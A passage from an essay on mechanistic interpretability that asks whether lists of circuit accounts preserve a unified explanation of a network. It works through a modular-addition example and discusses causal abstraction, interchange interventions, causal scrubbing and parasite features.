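Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it would be too strict to require that no combination of inactive circuits affects the output when removed. Inactive circuits can each add a little noise to a calculation, and normally this noise mostly cancels out. If 1,000 circuits each add +0.01 or −0.01, in roughly equal numbers, removing only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. Any division of such a network would fail the strict test, for much the same reason that worst-case proofs fail. They suggest testing only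 whether a decomposition holds under the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. This is reasonable, but they do not know how robust a decomposition must be for accounts of single prompts to combine into an account of the whole network.

### Weights that add and computations that do not

The effects of the parts may not add up, even if the parts themselves add up exactly in the weights. For example, a neuron might turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive inputs unchanged. If one part of the weights contributes 2 to its input and another contributes −1, the first part alone produces an output of 2 and the second alone produces 0. These outputs sum to 2, but the two parts together produce 1. An account of the neuron therefore has to include its response to the combined input, which does not follow from the two separate outputs.

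Bushnaq and colleagues have some reasons to expect such interactions to be manageable. A network that used the same layer to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to add months would make mistakes if the two processes disturbed each other, so training should discourage such interference. They also roughly measured how often two pieces strongly affect the same neurons at the same time, and most pairs scored low. Many of the high scores were between pieces in the same group, or involved a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. One of the four layers had many more interactions than the others, possibly because the method divided it badly. The measurement does not show how much any interaction affects the model's output.

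The attribution graphs made by Bushnaq and colleagues omit the functions that connect the pieces, so nobody can calculate the output from a graph without running the model. The researchers therefore describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

The same problem limits what we can learn about a decomposition from description length. The method looks for a short description of the weights that matter on each input, but weights with a short description can still take part in a complicated calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of this description a proxy for the length of an explanation of the calculation, and say they have no general way to measure how simple a part's calculation is.

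## How to test whether a division keeps the content

Description length and proofs let us compare explanations, but neither settles whether a list of circuit accounts implies everything that a unified explanation implies. To check this directly, we can combine philosophers' ideas about independent evidence with the methods that interpretability researchers use on single circuits. The resulting test is not an established benchmark. It has five steps:

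1. Fix the explanandum, including which inputs and alterations it covers and what counts as matching the network.
2. Write down the unified account, the circuit accounts and the composition rule before seeing the results they have to predict.
3. Derive predictions from the unified account and from the list, for new inputs and for alterations of several circuits at once. Compare both sets of predictions with what the network does.
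4. For each circuit account, and for the composition rule, look for evidence that is enough to accept it but not enough to accept the others.
5. Check whether evidence about one circuit should change what we expect of another.

If the unified account makes a correct prediction at step 3 that the list does not, the division has lost content. If the list passes step 3 but fails step 4, it has kept the content, but we cannot accept its members separately, so it is not a decomposition. A link at step 5 may point to a general claim that the list leaves out, but it does not rule out a division.

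### Choosing the explanandum

A small invented network shows how much depends on step 1. It adds modulo 13 using two equally weighted circuits, the first at frequency 1 and the second at frequency 5. By the formula for modular addition, an answer that is off by $d$ gets a score of $\cos(2\pi d/13)$ from the first circuit and $\cos(10\pi d/13)$ from the second, and the network adds the two scores.

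| Answer is off by | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.885 | −0.749 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.121 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.568 | 0.689 |
| 4 | −0.355 | −0.971 | −1.326 |
| 5 | −0.749 | 0.885 | 0.137 |
| 6 | −0.971 | −0.355 | −1.326 |

Each frequency alone scores the right answer only 0.115 above the highest-scoring wrong answer. Together, the two frequencies give a margin of 1.311, far more than the sum of their separate margins, 0.229. As in the network that adds modulo 113, each frequency gives a low score to the wrong answers that the other scores almost as high as the right one.

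Whether the two circuits interact depends on what we want to explain. They do not interact in producing the scores, which add exactly, but they interact strongly in producing the margin. If we only want to explain why the network answers correctly, the circuits look redundant, since either one alone gets all 169 sums right. The margin protects the network against noise. If noise could shift each total by up to 0.1 in either direction, a network with only one of these frequencies would sometimes answer wrongly, and a network with both never would.

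The large interaction in the margin doesn't prevent a division as long as each account includes its whole column of scores, because we can then add the columns to find the joint margin. As with the worst-case proofs, we lose content only if we reduce each account to a single number.

### Predicting the effects of alterations

Step 3 requires exact predictions about altered networks, and *causal abstraction* is a way to get them. It treats a network and an algorithm as *causal models*, in which each variable's value depends on the values of earlier ones. The algorithm correctly describes the network if altering matching variables in the two models has matching effects.

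Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result, and then adds the third. To test this on 2 + 3 + 4, we can run the network on another sum, such as 5 + 1 + 8, save the part of its activations that supposedly stores the first result, and put it into the run on 2 + 3 + 4. If the hypothesis is right, that part now holds 6 instead of 5, so the network should answer 10. If the part holds the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network should answer 11.

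This is an *interchange intervention*, a kind of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the exact output. An ordinary patching study might only test whether the output changes. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Geiger (2025) describes activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods in the same terms.

The swapped part need not be a set of neurons. Researchers often use a *mapping* to redescribe the activations, for example by rotating the axes. They swap one part of the new description, then convert everything back. *Distributed alignment search* finds a mapping automatically by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

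Interchange interventions can also alter two circuits at once. In the network that adds modulo 13, suppose we take the output of the frequency 1 circuit from a sum that equals 3, and the output of the frequency 5 circuit from a sum that equals 7. The two circuit accounts, with the rule that scores add, predict that the network will answer 2. This answer differs from 3 by 1 and from 7 by 5, so it receives about 0.885 from each circuit, for a total of about 1.771. The total is only 0.029 for 3 and 0.645 for 7. Someone who knew only that the network adds modulo 13 could not have predicted this answer. A unified account that included the formula could also predict it, so the list and the unified account do equally well on this alteration.

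Circuit accounts also make claims about location, so matching outputs are not quite enough to support them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions can leave open where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter form of causal abstraction, called *constructive*, assigns each variable its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups. These groups may consist of neurons or of parts of the description that a mapping produces.

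### Changing what should not matter

Interchange interventions mostly change information that should affect the output. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a complementary method that changes only what should make no difference. The researcher begins with a hypothesis about what information each part of the network carries. She then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those where the part should carry the same information. If the hypothesis says that a part is irrelevant, she can use any input. The network's behaviour should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct.

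One of the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 supposedly depends only on the last digits, 6 and 9. To test this, we could replace the pathway's activations with those from 46 + 29, which has the same last digits but a different sum. The model should still answer 95. If it doesn't, the pathway carries some other information that the model uses.

Most lists of circuit accounts depend on the claim that nothing outside the listed circuits matters, and causal scrubbing is a good way to test it. Researchers can also scrub all the circuits together to test whether small inaccuracies in the separate accounts add up to a large one. Redwood Research applied the method to how a small language model continues repeated text, and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

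However, a vague hypothesis passes easily. If it treats the whole network as one part that needs the whole input, scrubbing has nothing to replace, so the behaviour stays the same. A good score therefore means little unless we also know how many replacements the hypothesis allowed.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions have a similar weakness because researchers are free to choose the mapping between the algorithm and the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that for every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it, and that the network is large enough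 for the algorithm to fit.

The proof works because a layer that represents each input differently contains enough information to recover any variable that an algorithm might use. An unrestricted mapping can compute that variable itself and, after a swap, convert the result into whatever state makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The mapping then performs the computation that the algorithm supposedly describes in the network.

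Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They used the indirect-object task and a simple algorithm that checks which of two orders the names come in. With a flexible enough mapping, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, since it assumes that the network performs the task.

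This is a serious problem for step 3. If every algorithm can pass, then a list of circuit accounts or a unified account can pass even when it has nothing to do with how the network works. Several replies to this problem each add something to the test.

The mappings often fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. The problem had not appeared on new sentences that used the training names. So the inputs at step 3 should differ from those used to find the mapping in some respect that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

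*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this reply. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some mapping makes the interventions match, because the mapping would let us control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But it argues that a good explanation should also help us predict unobserved behaviour. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answers to those questions are the same. If she uses a general procedure for comparing, and can already tell "up" from "down", we should expect her to be able to compare arrows too. A mapping fitted only to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this unless it follows how the system itself represents things.

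Another reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations and other linear ones. This helps, but it isn't enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Suppose its value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that elsewhere a direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". The following numbers are invented:

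| State | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap moves "the man" to the position of "the woman" on a diagonal axis halfway between the neuron and the verb direction. This shifts the state by 1 along both the neuron and the verb direction, and the verb changes. It looks as if the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender, although by construction it does not.

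Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, because it joins a direction that only registers something to an unrelated direction that affects the output. They found one in Pythia-1B that makes gender appear to control the verb. The one they found in Llama-3.1-8B, on an addition task, is more worrying because a researcher could easily have believed the result. Adding 27 + 64 by hand requires carrying a 1, while adding 18 + 11 does not. If the model stored the carried 1 somewhere, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear mapping, they found a two-dimensional part of layer 20 where such swaps worked well. But when they removed that part, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1 per cent.

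The researchers acknowledge that later components might have compensated for the removal, so the result is strong evidence against a carrying circuit, but not proof. It shows why interchange interventions need to be combined with ablation or scrubbing. Otherwise, a list might include an account of a circuit that the model hardly uses.

Even with these precautions, more than one algorithm may pass, as Méloux and colleagues found in networks that compute XOR. If the algorithms that pass give different accounts of something we want to explain, we should choose alterations for which they predict different results.

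### Composition rules that do all the work

The easiest way to cheat is to put the missing content in the composition rule. In Friedman's trivial split, "P" and "if P then S" together imply S, whatever P is. We can do the same with circuits by adopting the rule "if all the circuit accounts are true, then the unified account is true". The circuit accounts and this rule together imply everything the unified account implies, even if the circuit accounts have almost no content.

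Nobody is likely to propose that rule openly, but it is easy to write a less obvious version by accident. Consider three rules for how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines its rough estimate of 36 + 59, somewhere near 92, with its last digit, 5:

- The model outputs the number closest to the estimate that has the right last digit.
- The model outputs the sum of the two inputs.
- A table gives the output for every combination of input and alteration tested so far.

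All three correctly predict that the model will answer 95. But the rule that the model outputs the sum of its inputs lets us derive every answer without using either circuit account. We could expose this by altering the last-digit pathway so that it yields 3. The closest-number rule then predicts 93, while the sum rule still predicts 95. The table's flaw is harder to expose because the table is built to match all the existing results. It fails only on untried combinations, for which it predicts nothing.

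The rule for combining the circuits should predict the network's output from the circuits' outputs alone. Researchers should state the rule before they alter several circuits together, and test it on combinations that the network never produces by itself, such as a frequency 1 circuit that indicates 3 alongside a frequency 5 circuit that indicates 7.

A rule that passes these tests may still contain most of the explanation. If two circuits each had ten possible results, and the outputs for the 100 combinations followed no pattern, the rule would need 100 entries. Researchers could test every entry, so the division might be legitimate by Friedman's standard, but it would be misleading to say that the two circuit accounts explain the behaviour. It is therefore worth counting how many predictions we lose without each circuit account, and how many we lose without the rule. In the network that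 adds modulo 13, the rule is only that the scores add, and nearly everything else in the explanation comes from the two columns.

### Evidence for each part

At step 4, we can look for an experiment that tests one account without settling the others. To test the frequency 1 account in the small network, we could disable the frequency 5 circuit and run all 169 sums. If the scores match the frequency 1 column, we have good reason to accept that account, but we have learned almost nothing about what the frequency 5 circuit does. Our evidence for the rule that scores add comes from the network's architecture instead.

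Running only the intact network would not be enough. Totals that matched the last column would support the formula as a whole, but they could also come from a network in which a single set of neurons computes both cosines and there are no separate circuits to describe.

For step 5, which is about expectations, one group of researchers could study the frequency 1 circuit and then predict how the frequency 5 circuit will respond to alterations. A second group that has studied neither circuit could try to predict the same responses. If the first group predicts better, the two accounts have something in common.

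In this example, evidence for one account should lend some support to the other. A researcher who found that one circuit gives its scores as a cosine would reasonably guess that the next one does too, since both came from the same training on the same task. Her guess does not make the accounts depend on each other, because she could still test each separately. But it relies on a general belief about what training produces, which is not in the list.

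We can then ask whether the list explains why both circuits have the same form. The circuits are more alike than the table suggests. If we multiply every number by 5, modulo 13, each circuit gives the scores the other gave before. For example, an answer that was off by 5 is now off by 25, which is one less than 26, so the frequency 1 circuit now scores it at 0.885, as the frequency 5 circuit did before. This follows from the two formulas, so the list contains the resemblance.

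The list does not explain how the resemblance came about, but neither does the single formula for the whole network, which only describes every circuit as a cosine. Explaining the resemblance would require showing why training on modular addition favours circuits of this kind. Whether leaving this out counts as losing content again depends on step 1. If the aim is to explain only how this network behaves, with or without alterations, the list omits nothing. If the aim is also to explain why the circuits are alike, replacing an explanation that covers training with a list of circuits loses content.

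### Experiments that cover part of the test

Pîslar and colleagues ran an experiment similar to part of this test. In their network for adding three numbers, the early layers kept the numbers separate and the last layer held only the total. In the layers between, no single account was right about every input. At layer 7, for example, swaps sometimes worked as if the network had already added the first two numbers and sometimes as if it had not. The researchers therefore combined several accounts, assigning each input to one of them.

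They also allowed a trivial account, in which the part they swap holds the final total. This account is always accurate but gives no information about the intermediate steps. They therefore measured the *strength* of a combination by the share of inputs it assigned to accounts other than the trivial one. When they required an accuracy of 90 per cent or more, combinations were stronger than single accounts. At 80 per cent, the advantage disappeared. On a second task, working out whether a logical expression is true, single accounts covered at most about half of the 64 possible inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

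This is good evidence that one account may be wrong where several are right. It is weaker evidence for a successful division, because of how the researchers assigned accounts to inputs. They tried the swaps on every pair of inputs, then gave each account the largest group of inputs on which it did well enough. The assignment is part of the composition rule, and it comes from the same results that the combination is supposed to explain. An account will look better if we apply it only where it succeeds, even if those inputs have nothing else in common.

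A rule that researchers could state in advance would be more convincing. Pîslar and colleagues give an illustrative rule that chooses the account by whether the first number is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or larger. This rule takes a few words to state, but an arbitrary assignment of 1,000 inputs to three accounts could take about 1,585 bits. The earlier *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) also looked for the largest set of inputs on which an account holds, but required every swap within the set to succeed. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid because a single failed swap would be enough to reject the account.

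Their accuracy measure also covers only swaps between inputs assigned to the same account, so it does not show what happens when an activation comes from an input assigned to a different one. Since only one account applies to each input, the experiment did not alter two circuits together.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The tools did not provide circuit accounts, so the result is not evidence against dividing an explanation into circuits. But it shows that step 3 needs a comparison with people or agents who have no explanation, since many predictions may be easy without one.

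Merullo and colleagues' work on GPT-2 medium is relevant to step 5 because they used what they had learned about certain heads from sentences with names to predict correctly what those heads would do with colours. Bushnaq and colleagues removed many parts of a network in combination, which is one kind of joint alteration. None of these four experiments compared a unified account with a list of circuit accounts on the same joint alterations, or tested a composition rule separately from the circuits it combines. A network trained on modular addition would suit both tests, because researchers can run every sum and already have accounts of the separate frequencies. They could also swap the outputs of two circuits to see whether a 3 and a 7 really give a 2.
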